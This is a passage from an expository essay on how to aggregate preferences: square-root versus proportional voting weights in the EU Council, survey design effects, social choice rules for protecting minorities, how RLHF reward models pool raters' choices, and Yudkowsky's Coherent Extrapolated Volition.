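*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) calls Penrose's assumption "random voting", meaning that compatriots agree no more often than chance would produce, not that they vote thoughtlessly. In a country of 1 million such voters, 95% of referendums would end with between 49.9% and 50.1% voting yes. Real votes are seldom that close, but Poland's president and prime minister still invoked Penrose when European governments negotiated new voting rules for the Council.

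### Weights that maximise total benefit

*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) looks for the voting weights that maximize the total benefit to all citizens. If 62% of a country's people support a proposal, 38% oppose it, and everyone cares equally, the country's net gain from passing it is proportional to the surplus of supporters, 24% of the population. The vote of the country's delegate shows only which side is larger, so the best weight is the average surplus expected behind such a vote.

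In their example, two countries have one voter each and a third has three. Everyone votes independently, gaining 1 if their side wins and losing 1 if it loses. The three voters in the largest country are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives the majority there a surplus of 3 votes, and otherwise split two to one, which gives it a surplus of 1. The average surplus is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, and the total benefit averages 1.75. With weights proportional to population (1, 1 and 3), the largest country would decide every vote and the average benefit would fall to 1.5.

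The result changes if the three compatriots always agree. Their surplus is then always 3, and proportional weights are best. Those weights let their country decide, which produces an average benefit of 3, compared with 2.5 if each country has one vote. The populations are the same in both cases, so the best weights also depend on how often compatriots agree.

### Equal influence over a range of options

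Councils often decide how high a tax should be, not just whether to have one, so Kurz, Maaser and Napel extended Penrose's question to a range of options. In their model, each delegate wants what the median voter at home wants, the person with as many compatriots on one side as on the other. The council then chooses the position of its weighted median delegate.

A person in a country of n people has a 1 in n chance of being its median voter. A delegate's chance of being decisive must therefore be proportional to their country's population if everyone is to have the same chance of determining the final outcome. For example, the delegate of a country four times as large must be decisive four times as often.

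If all opinions are independent, a median of 4 million opinions varies half as much as a median of 1 million, so the larger country's delegate is twice as likely to be near the centre of the council. Doubling that delegate's weight then gives four times the influence, in proportion to population, which is the square-root rule again. But if compatriots share opinions that differ between countries, the two medians vary almost equally, and the larger country's delegate needs four times the weight.

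### Why a tiny country share is enough

These results for total benefit and equal influence lead to nearly the same formula. As before, a person's ideal point is the overall average plus a group part with variance B and an individual part with variance W. If we add up these departures from the average for all n people in a country, the group part enters n times with the same value and contributes n²B to the variance of the total. The individual parts are unrelated, so they contribute only nW. The typical size of the total is the square root of this variance:

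weight ∝ √(n²B + nW)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For yes-or-no votes, the expected surplus follows this formula if the distribution of surpluses is roughly bell-shaped. The ICC for these votes, B/(B + W), is the correlation between two compatriots' votes. Kurz and colleagues' result has the same form, except that W is multiplied by π/2, or about 1.57, because medians vary more from sample to sample than averages do.

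The table applies the formula to countries of 1 million and 4 million people.

| ICC | Weight of the larger country, if the smaller has 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.03 |
| 1 in a million | 3.16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.99 |
| 5% | 4.00 |

An ICC of one millionth is enough to move the ratio of the weights more than halfway from the square-root rule to proportional weighting. The ratio is 2.9 with the factor of π/2 and 3.2 without it.

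A small shared difference is enough because individual differences cancel out in a large group, while shared ones do not. In the average of a million people, the individual parts shrink to a thousandth of their usual size, but the shared part stays as large as it was. The two contribute equally in a group of W/B people, which is 19 when the ICC is 5%. In any country much larger than that, the shared part dominates.

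An ICC of 5% was a weak reason for national tailoring, but the choice of weights doesn't depend on whether the ICC is 5% or 50%. Correcting the ICC for errors in people's answers doesn't matter much for that choice either.

Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, tested this by simulating the 27 states then in the European Union. They gave each state a weight proportional to its population raised to a power, and tried every power from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 to find the one that came closest to giving all citizens equal influence. A power of about 0.5, the square root, was best when countries did not differ. Once the variance between countries reached a few millionths of the variance within them, a power much closer to 1, which makes weights proportional to population, did better.

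The best exponent fell slightly short of 1, because a small change in weights often has no effect on which delegates can form a majority. The remedy is to choose weights that make each delegate's voting power proportional to population. In a similar simulation with 28 states, this made the remaining inequality in influence up to 20 times smaller. Both simulations assumed that a simple majority decides, but the real Council requires larger majorities. Kurz and colleagues show that proportional voting power still works under such rules if countries differ enough, but that the square-root result does not hold.

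### The same result for yes-or-no votes

In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch instead sought weights that would keep the council's tally as close as possible to the result of a referendum among all citizens. The best weight for a country was the expected margin between its yes and no votes, which is the surplus Barberà and Jackson had found.

Kirsch then dropped the assumption of independence. In one model, a church, a tradition or the media creates a common belief about each proposal, which makes people in the country more likely to vote the same way. The margin then grows in proportion to the population, and so should the country's weight. If the correlation between two citizens' votes is 5%, a typical referendum splits about 59 to 41, whatever the size of the country. With independent voters, a country of 1 million people would typically split 50.04 to 49.96.

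Penrose's own measure of power also changes. With a correlation of 5%, a voter's chance of being decisive at home falls to roughly 1 in 280,000 in the country of 1 million and 1 in 1.1 million in the country of 4 million. The chance is now about four times as high in the smaller country, instead of twice as high.

Not every kind of influence has this effect. In Kirsch's other model, voters tend to copy each other, and the square-root rule still holds as long as this tendency is weak. Above a threshold, proportional weights are best. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) reports that the best weight exactly at the threshold is population to the power of ¾. Weak copying has so little effect because the correlation it creates between two random compatriots shrinks as the country grows. The formula assumes that B is the same in large and small countries.

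### If large countries are more varied

Barberà and Jackson give an example in which B does depend on size. Suppose every country consists of blocks of 1 million people who always agree, while different blocks are independent. Everyone in a country of 1 million then agrees, but two random Germans have a correlation of 1/83, because Germany has 83 blocks. France has 59 blocks, and the best weights for Germany and France are 7.3 and 6.2, close to the square-root ratio. If instead every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population.

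The first version explained 96% of the variation in the Council weights agreed in the Treaty of Nice, compared with 81% for weights proportional to population. The draft European constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights, which fit the second version exactly. Barberà and Jackson doubt that either version is realistic, because Malta surely has more than one block but probably has fewer than Germany.

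The best weights can also fall between the two rules. If the ICC is 5% in the country of 1 million and 2.5% in the country of 4 million, the larger country should get about 2.8 times the weight of the smaller one. Kirsch similarly found that any power of population between ½ and 1 can be best if the common belief is weaker in larger countries. An average ICC from a survey cannot show which weights are best, because it does not show whether opinion in large countries varies less from issue to issue.

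### Benefit is not the same as influence

People can have equal influence on a vote but unequal chances of getting what they want. If all members of a country agree, each is satisfied whenever their delegate wins, even though none of them had much influence on the delegate. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) summarises earlier work on this case, which found that maximising total benefit requires weights proportional to population, while equalising people's expected benefit requires one vote per country. If voters are independent, weights proportional to the square root of population achieve both aims, but the more compatriots agree, the more a union has to choose between the two aims.

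The formula also fails for total benefit when the council chooses from a range of options. Suppose a country of 4 million wants a tax of 0%, and three countries of 1 million want 3%, 6% and 9%, with everyone in each country agreeing. Proportional weights give the largest country a majority, so the tax is 0%. With square-root weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the median is 3%. The total loss, counted in millions of people, depends on how we measure it:

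| Tax | Loss as distance | Loss as squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (proportional weights) | 18 | 126 |
| 3% (square-root weights) | 21 | 81 |

Maaser and Napel (2012), in *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-maximizing Voting Weights*, found the same pattern in simulations with 25 constituencies. When the loss was the distance and the standard deviation between constituencies was eight times that within them, the best powers were 0.95 to 0.97. When the loss was the squared distance, they stayed between 0.47 and 0.68.

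A ratio of eight corresponds to an ICC of 98%, far above any found in the surveys of values. At an ICC of 10%, the median of the whole population is usually close to its mean, so the results for the two kinds of loss should be more alike. A low ICC is therefore a strong argument for proportional weights if the aim is equal influence or if the votes are yes-or-no, but a much weaker one if the aim is to minimise the total loss from decisions about levels.

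### Opinions that cross borders

All these results assume that opinions in different countries are independent, but Danes and Swedes, for example, often agree. Barberà and Jackson point out that without this assumption the best rule might not be a weighted vote, because each country's vote would also be evidence about opinion in other countries.

Kirsch and Langner show that if a strong common belief spans the whole union, any weights are about equally good, since all the delegates vote the same way. In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) studied voters who influence each other across borders. When this influence is weak, each country should get a fixed amount of weight plus an amount that rises with the square root of its population. When it is strong and divides the union into two opposing camps, only the difference between the camps'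 total weights matters.

Regional blocs can strengthen the case for proportional weights. If three countries of 1 million people each always vote together against a country of 4 million, square-root weights give the bloc 3 votes and the large country 2, so 3 million people outvote 4 million. Proportional weights avoid this because a bloc gets the same weight as a single country with the same population.

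### From surveys to constitutions

An ICC from a survey measures how far apart countries are on one question, while the B in the formula measures how much their positions vary over all the decisions a council will face. A religious country may stand out on divorce but not on fishing quotas, while a landlocked country might stand out on fishing quotas. Kurz and colleagues mention that separate policy areas could have separate voting rules, with proportional weights for agriculture and fisheries and perhaps square-root weights for competition policy.

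The ICC of opinions on a scale is also higher than the correlation between votes. If a proposal splits the union evenly, an ICC of 10% corresponds to a correlation of about 6% between two compatriots' votes. Neither difference is likely to justify the square-root rule in a union of large countries, because the correlation would have to be thousands of times smaller than surveys suggest. It would be better to measure the correlation from votes. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) develops a way to estimate how strongly voters in a group influence each other and to calculate council weights from the result.

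Some people object that a constitution should ignore current opinion, since it has to last for generations and should not favour whoever is in the majority now. Kurz and colleagues accept that there may be moral reasons to set B to zero for this purpose, and avoid recommending specific weights for the European Union. But they warn that independence is a fragile assumption that needs special justification.

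The formula can ignore who holds which opinion without setting B to zero. It treats all countries alike except for their size, and uses only the fact that compatriots tend to agree, not what they agree about. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, add that if compatriots had nothing in common, there should be no objection to redrawing constituencies to be equal in size, so that every delegate could have one vote.

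### Sampling countries and people

Survey researchers who want to estimate a world average face the same arithmetic. If they choose countries at random and interview m people in each, the total of one country's answers has a variance of m²B + mW. As with raters who each make many choices, extra answers from the same country add less information than answers from new countries. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

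design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 20 countries, 100 people in each and an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.9. The 2,000 answers therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 183 independent answers would (2,000/10.9). The ICC should not be corrected for measurement error here, because errors in the answers also make the average less precise.

The table compares this sample with others, again with an ICC of 0.10.

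| Countries | People per country | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 191 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 690 |

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.10, more interviews in the same 20 countries can never raise the effective sample size above 20/0.10 = 200. Spreading 2,000 interviews over 40 countries instead of 20 nearly doubles the effective sample size. The five-country survey of preferences between language models' answers had 15,000 participants. For estimating the world average of a quantity with an ICC of 0.10, their answers would be worth about 50 independent ones, even if the five countries had been chosen at random. With an ICC of 0.01, they would be worth about 480.

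Adding a country to a survey costs more than adding an interview, because it requires translations and local staff. If starting work in a country costs as much as C interviews, the most precise average for a given budget comes from interviewing about √(C × W/B) people per country, where W is the variance within countries and B is the variance between them. With C at 1,000, that is about 95 people when the ICC, B/(B + W), is 0.10 and 315 when it is 0.01. Because the ICC is higher for questions about religion than for questions about basic values, a survey about religion should cover more countries and interview fewer people in each.

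The design effect assumes that the countries in the sample represent a larger set of countries. If a union has 20 members of equal size and the survey covers them all, the choice of countries adds no uncertainty. The same 2,000 answers then give an average as precise as one from about 2,200 independent answers, and further interviews do make it more precise. If the members differ in size, an answer from a country of 4 million should count four times as much as one from a country of 1 million when both have the same number of respondents. If the aim is to estimate the average over all people, this weighting does not depend on the ICC, unlike the weights in a council.

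Researchers also need to interview more people per country if they want to know what each country's citizens think, or how opinions differ among them. A minority that makes up 2% of a country would have about two members in a sample of 100, and interviewing more people in other countries would not show what that minority wants.

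## Averages, majorities and protection for minorities

A good survey can show that 2% of a country's people want something different from everyone else, but not how much their wishes should count. When a single outcome has to serve everybody, that weight depends on the rule for combining preferences, even if we know everyone's preferences exactly.

Suppose 100 people must choose between three school timetables. A has daily religious lessons, B has none, and C has one a week. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. Sixty people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other forty get the reverse. Everyone gets 0.45 from C.

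| Rule | How it chooses | Choice | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Highest total utility | A (60, against 45 for C and 40 for B) | How much each person gains or loses, on a common scale |
| Majority | The option that wins every two-way vote | A | Which of two options each person prefers |
| Borda count | Most points, with 2 for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third | A (120, against 100 for C and 80 for B) | Each person's ranking |
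| Maximin over individuals | Highest utility for the worst-off person | C | Who is worst off under each option |
| Maximin over groups | Highest average utility for the worst-off group | A or C | Everyone's utility on a common scale, and everyone's group |
| Nash bargaining | Highest product of everyone's gains over a fallback, here 0 | C | Each person's gains on their own scale, and the fallback |
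| Random dictatorship | The favourite of one person drawn at random | A with a 60% chance, B with 40% | Each person's favourite |

Maximin over groups picks C if the forty form a group of their own, because A gives that group nothing. If they are split evenly between two groups of 50, A gives each group an average of 0.6, so the rule picks A. Maximin over individuals picks C in both cases, because A gives each of the forty 0.

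### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The example assumes that everyone gets the same utility from their favourite option. If the forty cared twice as much about the timetable, their utilities would double, and B would have the highest total, with 80 against 63 for C and 60 for A. The majority would still choose A. Adding up utilities can therefore protect a minority with strong preferences, but only if we can compare how strongly different people feel.

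Nash bargaining avoids this comparison. It chooses the option with the largest product of people's gains over the fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Doubling the forty people's utilities multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same. But the choice depends heavily on the fallback, because someone who can do well without an agreement has a stronger position.

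Majority voting and the Borda count need only people's rankings of the options. Condorcet and Borda, 18th-century pioneers of social choice theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), already knew that such rules have problems, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no option wins. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of modest conditions. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue that the most promising way out is to use richer information about people's well-being, including comparisons between people.

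### Why anonymous rules ignore where variation lies

An *anonymous rule* uses only people's utilities, not their names or countries. All the rules in the table are anonymous except maximin over groups.

Suppose 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. If the 60 live in one country and the 40 in another, all the variance in who prefers A lies between countries. If each country has 30 supporters of A and 20 of B, none of it does. The totals are the same in both cases, so every anonymous rule, meaning one that ignores who holds which preference, gives the same result. Similarly, if six people's scores for tradition average 7, the average stays 7 however we distribute the people between the two countries.

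Whether countries account for 2% or 36% of the variance makes no difference to these rules, but the total amount and shape of the disagreement do matter. Anonymity doesn't hold for voting through delegates, where moving voters between countries can change the result.

One objection is that people may suffer more when their whole group loses than when they lose as individuals. If so, moving someone to another country changes how much a loss hurts them, as well as which country they belong to. An anonymous rule that uses utilities can take this into account, but one that uses only rankings may miss it.

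### Protecting groups

Maximin over groups does depend on where the variation lies, and a small share between groups can change its choice. Suppose two groups of 50 people both start with 20 supporters of B, and we gradually swap members to put more of these supporters in the first group. When the first group has 27 of them, A gives it an average of 0.46, and the rule still selects A. With 28, the average falls to 0.44, and the rule switches to C. At that point, only about 11% of the variance in who prefers A lies between the groups.

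The threshold is lower with more groups, because the worst-off of many groups is usually further from the average. Among 60 large countries of equal size whose averages follow a bell curve, the worst-off is typically about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. A country share of about 2% is then enough for the rule to pick C. The threshold also depends on how good the compromise is. If C gave everyone only 0.3, the share in the two-group case would have to be about 38%.

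This rule can miss people whose views are unusual in every group. In the surveys that Desmet and colleagues analysed, differences between ethnic groups accounted for only about 1% of the disagreement within countries. A rule that protected the worst-off ethnic group would leave most dissenters unprotected, including those within that group. Whoever draws the group boundaries can also change the result without changing anyone's preferences.

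The best argument for protecting groups is that the same people may lose repeatedly. Suppose a society of 100 people takes 25 decisions, each by 60 votes to 40. If the same forty people are always in the minority, they lose all 25. If the forty are instead drawn at random each time, the average person wins 15 times, and only about 1% of people win fewer than ten times. The two societies look the same on any single decision. An anonymous rule can distinguish them if it is applied to all 25 decisions together, because each person's utilities then cover whole packages of decisions.

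### Protecting individuals

Maximin over individuals protects scattered minorities, but it can impose large losses on everyone else. Suppose C gives one person 0.04 and the other 99 people 0.45, while a new option gives everyone 0.05. The rule picks the new option, so 99 people each lose 0.40 for one person to gain 0.01.

Maximin over individuals also rewards lying. If we add an option D to the original utilities, giving the sixty 0.7 and the forty 0.35, maximin still picks C. But if one of the sixty claims that C is worth only 0.3 to them, it switches to D, and the liar gets 0.7 instead of 0.45. People can manipulate the sum too, but it takes more of them. With only A, B and C available, at least 28 of the forty would have to claim that C was worth 1 to them for C to overtake A. Economists have proved that, except for dictatorship, every non-random voting rule that is based on rankings and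 allows three or more outcomes sometimes rewards lying.

Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. If C gives everyone 0.45 but we measure each utility with an error of about 0.1, the lowest of 100 measurements will typically be around 0.20, and the lowest of 10,000 around 0.07. The average of 100 measurements will usually be wrong by only about 0.01. In a large survey, the result of maximin over individuals therefore tends to depend on whoever's utility was measured with the largest error.

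A compromise is to maximise the average utility of the worst-off tenth of people. This rule is anonymous, so it protects scattered minorities, but in a group of 100 no individual has more than a tenth of the weight. In the example with D, it would pick C despite the lie, because the worst-off tenth would appear to get 0.435 from C and 0.35 from D.

### Lotteries and proportional shares

So far, the group has had to choose one option and keep it. If it can toss a coin between A and B, everyone has an expected utility of 0.5, which is better than the 0.45 from C. Under maximin over individuals, the coin toss is then the best choice, as long as we judge people's prospects before the toss and not their outcomes after it. For a recurring decision, such as a canteen menu, the group can use A on half the days and B on the other half.

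Nash bargaining leads to unequal shares. If the chance of A is p, the sixty each expect p and the forty each expect 1 − p. The rule maximises:

p<sup>60</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>40</sup>

The maximum is at p = 0.6, so A gets 60% and B gets 40%. Random dictatorship gives the same shares in this example. It needs no group labels or comparisons of utility, and nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. But it ignores compromises, so C would get no share even if it gave everyone a utility of 0.99.

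Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, adapted this idea to language models. Developers usually know only how often raters prefer one answer to another. This doesn't reveal how many people have each answer as their favourite, but it does set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is answer B prefers it to every other answer, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest percentage B gets against any other answer. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability in proportion to this limit.

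In the timetable example, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 40% for C. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 43%, 29% and 29%. C is nobody's favourite but still gets more than a quarter, because people's full rankings are not known. A group can gain by misreporting, but if it makes up a share w of the population, its favourite can never get a probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 70% for a group of 40%.

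Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's real rankings of 20 films. Standard methods recommended films that people preferred to a random film about 78% of the time, but they never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method recommended films that people preferred to a random one only 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least about half of its proportional share. In the tests with language models, by contrast, a program or another model generated the preferences.

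### Rights and supermajorities

Other protections need neither group labels nor measurements of utility. A supermajority rule allows a change only if, say, two thirds of people support it. Any 34 of the 100 people can then block a change, wherever they live. If C is the current timetable, the sixty who want A are too few to replace it.

But if A is the current timetable, the same rule protects the sixty, and the forty cannot get even the compromise. Supermajorities protect the existing arrangement, which helps minorities only if that arrangement treats them well. They also do nothing for a minority too small to block a change. A threshold of 90% would let any 11 people block A, but it would also let them block any useful reform.

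Rights take some matters out of the vote. Parents' right to withdraw their children from religious lessons protects a secular family in a devout town, even if nobody has identified secular families as a group. Rights that specify how people must be treated, such as the right to a fair trial before imprisonment, are also harder to manipulate than maximin, because courts don't need to measure how bad the treatment feels. But someone still has to decide which rights people have, and a majority may choose only those it values itself.

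Rights can also conflict with what everyone wants. The *Pareto criterion* requires a society to choose one outcome over another if everyone prefers it. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators*, the economist Amartya Sen showed that a society can't apply this criterion while also letting individuals decide even one personal matter each. Sen called this the impossibility of a Paretian liberal.

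Suppose Eva, a vegetarian, and Finn have one steak between them. Eva would prefer that nobody eat it, but would rather eat it herself than have Finn eat it. Finn would most like Eva to eat it, because he hopes to convert her, but would rather eat it himself than let it go to waste. If each has the right to decide what they eat, Eva refuses the steak and Finn eats it, even though both would have preferred Eva to eat it. The conflict arises only because each cares about the other's diet, so one solution is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives.

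### Pooled choices hide how much people care

Developers of language models also use an aggregation rule, perhaps without deliberately choosing it, when they combine many raters' choices in one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward model training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means how often, on average, raters prefer an answer to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

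The winner of a Borda count can depend on which other options are included. A wins in the timetable example, but B wins if we add two slightly worse versions of B that everyone ranks just below it. First place is then worth four points, and B gets 280 points to A's 240. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and 60% of people still prefer A to everything else. This matters for language models because a model usually writes the answers that raters compare, so the kinds of answers it tends to write can affect which one wins.

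Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which pooling people's choices hides how much they care. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college applications, and asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are from richer families and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, and the students who need it lose a great deal.

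Suppose that in this example 80% of users get a utility of 0.6 from other content and 0.5 from information about the grant, while the other 20% get 0 from other content and 1 from information about the grant. Average utility is 0.60 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0.48 if it doesn't. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. For this one population, leaving out the grant gives a ratio of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25.

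Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. The table applies this to the students. Its last column gives the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee for all possible populations if each person makes only one choice.

| β | Richer students who choose other content | Poorer students who choose the grant | All choices for other content | Lowest guaranteed distortion |
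|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 47% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 46% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 49.9% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 58% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices lead to worse results. When β is low, people with weak preferences choose almost at random, so their choices largely cancel out and the poorer students' strong preference decides the result. When β is 10, even a weak preference shows up in most choices and counts for nearly half as much as a strong one, so the richer students outvote the others. Random errors are useful here because people make more of them when they care less, so the errors indicate how strong a preference is.

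No method can avoid this problem entirely with one choice per person. For large β, the lowest possible distortion is about β/2. *Nash learning*, which is unrelated to Nash bargaining, achieves this minimum by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. A pooled reward model has a distortion of at least about β, and this can grow exponentially with β if the trained model must stay close to the original one, as developers usually require. These results are for the least favourable populations, so the losses with real users could be much smaller.

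Choices also don't reveal how well off people are. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons identify only the differences between answers' scores. We could add 10 to every score in one group's reward model without changing any predicted choice, but maximin would then always treat the other group as worse off. Developers who want to protect the worst-off group therefore have to make an assumption about how the groups' scales compare.

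### Experiments with built-in groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin over groups to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's choices. The method groups raters by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then repeatedly adjusts the language model to suit whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

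All the groups in their experiments were artificial. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on everyone's choices wrote positive but long reviews, while the maximin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was a favourable test, because a review can easily satisfy both groups. That isn't possible when one group wants daily religious lessons on the timetable and another wants none.

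Another experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than chance, presumably because the reward model had learned the majority's opposite preferences.

Maximin training works less well if the worst-off group is also small, because there is then little data to train that group's reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) addressed this in *SharedRep-RLHF*. Like the personalised reward models, their method uses features shared by everyone and separate weights, in this case one set for each group. They too used artificial groups, designed to have something in common. For film reviews, both groups liked brevity, but the minority cared more about a positive tone. When the minority made up 1% of the raters,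 its average score was 0.69 with shared features and 0.59 with the earlier method, compared with 0.81 for a model given the true preferences.

On mathematics problems, shared features helped when the minority made up 10% of raters or less, but the earlier method did better at 15% and 20%. Borrowing from others helps most when a group has little data of its own, just as the group average is most useful when a person has little data.

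In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, while separate models for clusters of similar raters predicted 67.9%. Using separate models also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the pooled model's failure to a dominant majority, but each of the three simulated groups had 20 raters. The experiment therefore shows that pooling conflicting preferences can fail even without a majority.

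### Experiments with real groups

These simulations show that a method can protect groups that differ sharply, but they don't show that real groups differ that much. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used the choices of 21 real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of their choices. Separate models for two clusters of raters, grouped by their choices, predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The gain was much smaller than in the simulation, but all three models were barely better than chance, so they might have missed real differences between the raters.

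Two other papers used real survey answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) treated countries as groups and gave more weight during training to the countries that the model fitted worst. This improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tried to reproduce the whole distribution of opinions within a country. On one question, standard training favoured the view held by 56% of people, while the new method also produced a view held by only 8%.

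The most detailed test with real groups is in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which used the ratings that 3,369 people had given to four coffees. The paper treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one choice per person. The groups overlapped and were based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, with everyone together as a sixth group.

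Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix of coffees, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, meaning that the best single mix for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. A method that took account of people's groups reduced the distortion to 1.08 by serving different mixes to different people, so it is a form of tailoring rather than a better rule for a shared outcome.

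Choosing among the four coffees at random had a distortion of 1.12 for the worst-served group, lower than Nash learning's. Compared with random choice, Nash learning raised average utility across all the drinkers but lowered the average for several groups. If everyone had to drink the same mix, the better method would depend on whether we cared more about the average drinker or the worst-served group.

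## Deliberation and the search for shared values

When sixty people want daily religious lessons and forty want none, it is hard to satisfy everyone with one timetable, because every rule for combining their preferences takes those preferences as given. If the two groups came to agree, nearly any rule would give the same result. Some schemes therefore look for values that people already share, or would share if they knew more and thought for longer.

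### What people would want after reflection

The most ambitious scheme is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, was looking for a goal for an AI far more capable than any human, and did not want its programmers to impose their morality on everyone else.

A person's *volition*, in his sense, is what they would choose if they were not mistaken. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is box B despite his decision to ask for A. To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out what someone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further together with others. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

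Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

The AI would act only where volitions are *coherent*, meaning that many people's clear and predictable wishes agree and few people strongly object. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could offset a weak, muddled one of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky made these rules provisional, because a system that needs near-unanimous agreement to change its own rules could be stuck with its designers' first attempt.

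The AI should not interfere where people's wishes do not agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but leave the choice of toppings to them.

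Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect coherence. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Suppose two groups of 49 people each wish their own group 1 unit of good and the other group 1 unit of harm, while two further people wish each group 1 unit of good. The wishes for each group then add up to 49 − 49 + 2 = 2 units of good. But 98 of the 100 people still want to harm the other group, so the argument is about the sum of people's wishes and does not show that they agree.

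### Are human minds alike enough?

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason to think that people share most of their mental machinery. If an ability requires six genes and 10% of people carry each one, only one person in a million has all six, so natural selection hardly favours any of them. A gene that depends on others can spread easily only once those others are nearly universal. Complex machinery, such as the brain systems behind joy and anger, should therefore be shared by the whole species, apart from some differences between the sexes.

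Readers of the essay pointed out exceptions. Some genetic variants are useful only while they are rare, so they neither disappear nor become universal. A gene can also spread when only 20% of people have the gene it depends on, although selection for it is then five times weaker. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) draws on two authors who accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years, but dispute part of the claim that human psychology has stayed the same.

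Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument is about which parts human minds have, not how those parts vary. He writes that all birds have wings, but some have slightly smoother feathers. Similarly, everyone may be capable of compassion, loyalty and disgust but give them different weights, and people argue about those weights. When one reader guessed that the essay was a step towards a morality common to all humans, Yudkowsky replied that this was not its purpose.

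He came closer to that claim in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, published later that summer. If Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally does not, one of them may be mistaken about what their own values imply. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he might still be influenced by a religious upbringing that he no longer accepts as a guide. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that some people are beyond the reach of argument, though he thinks they can still be wrong. This poses a more practical problem for a scheme that predicts what people would want, because more facts and arguments might not change Bob's wishes.

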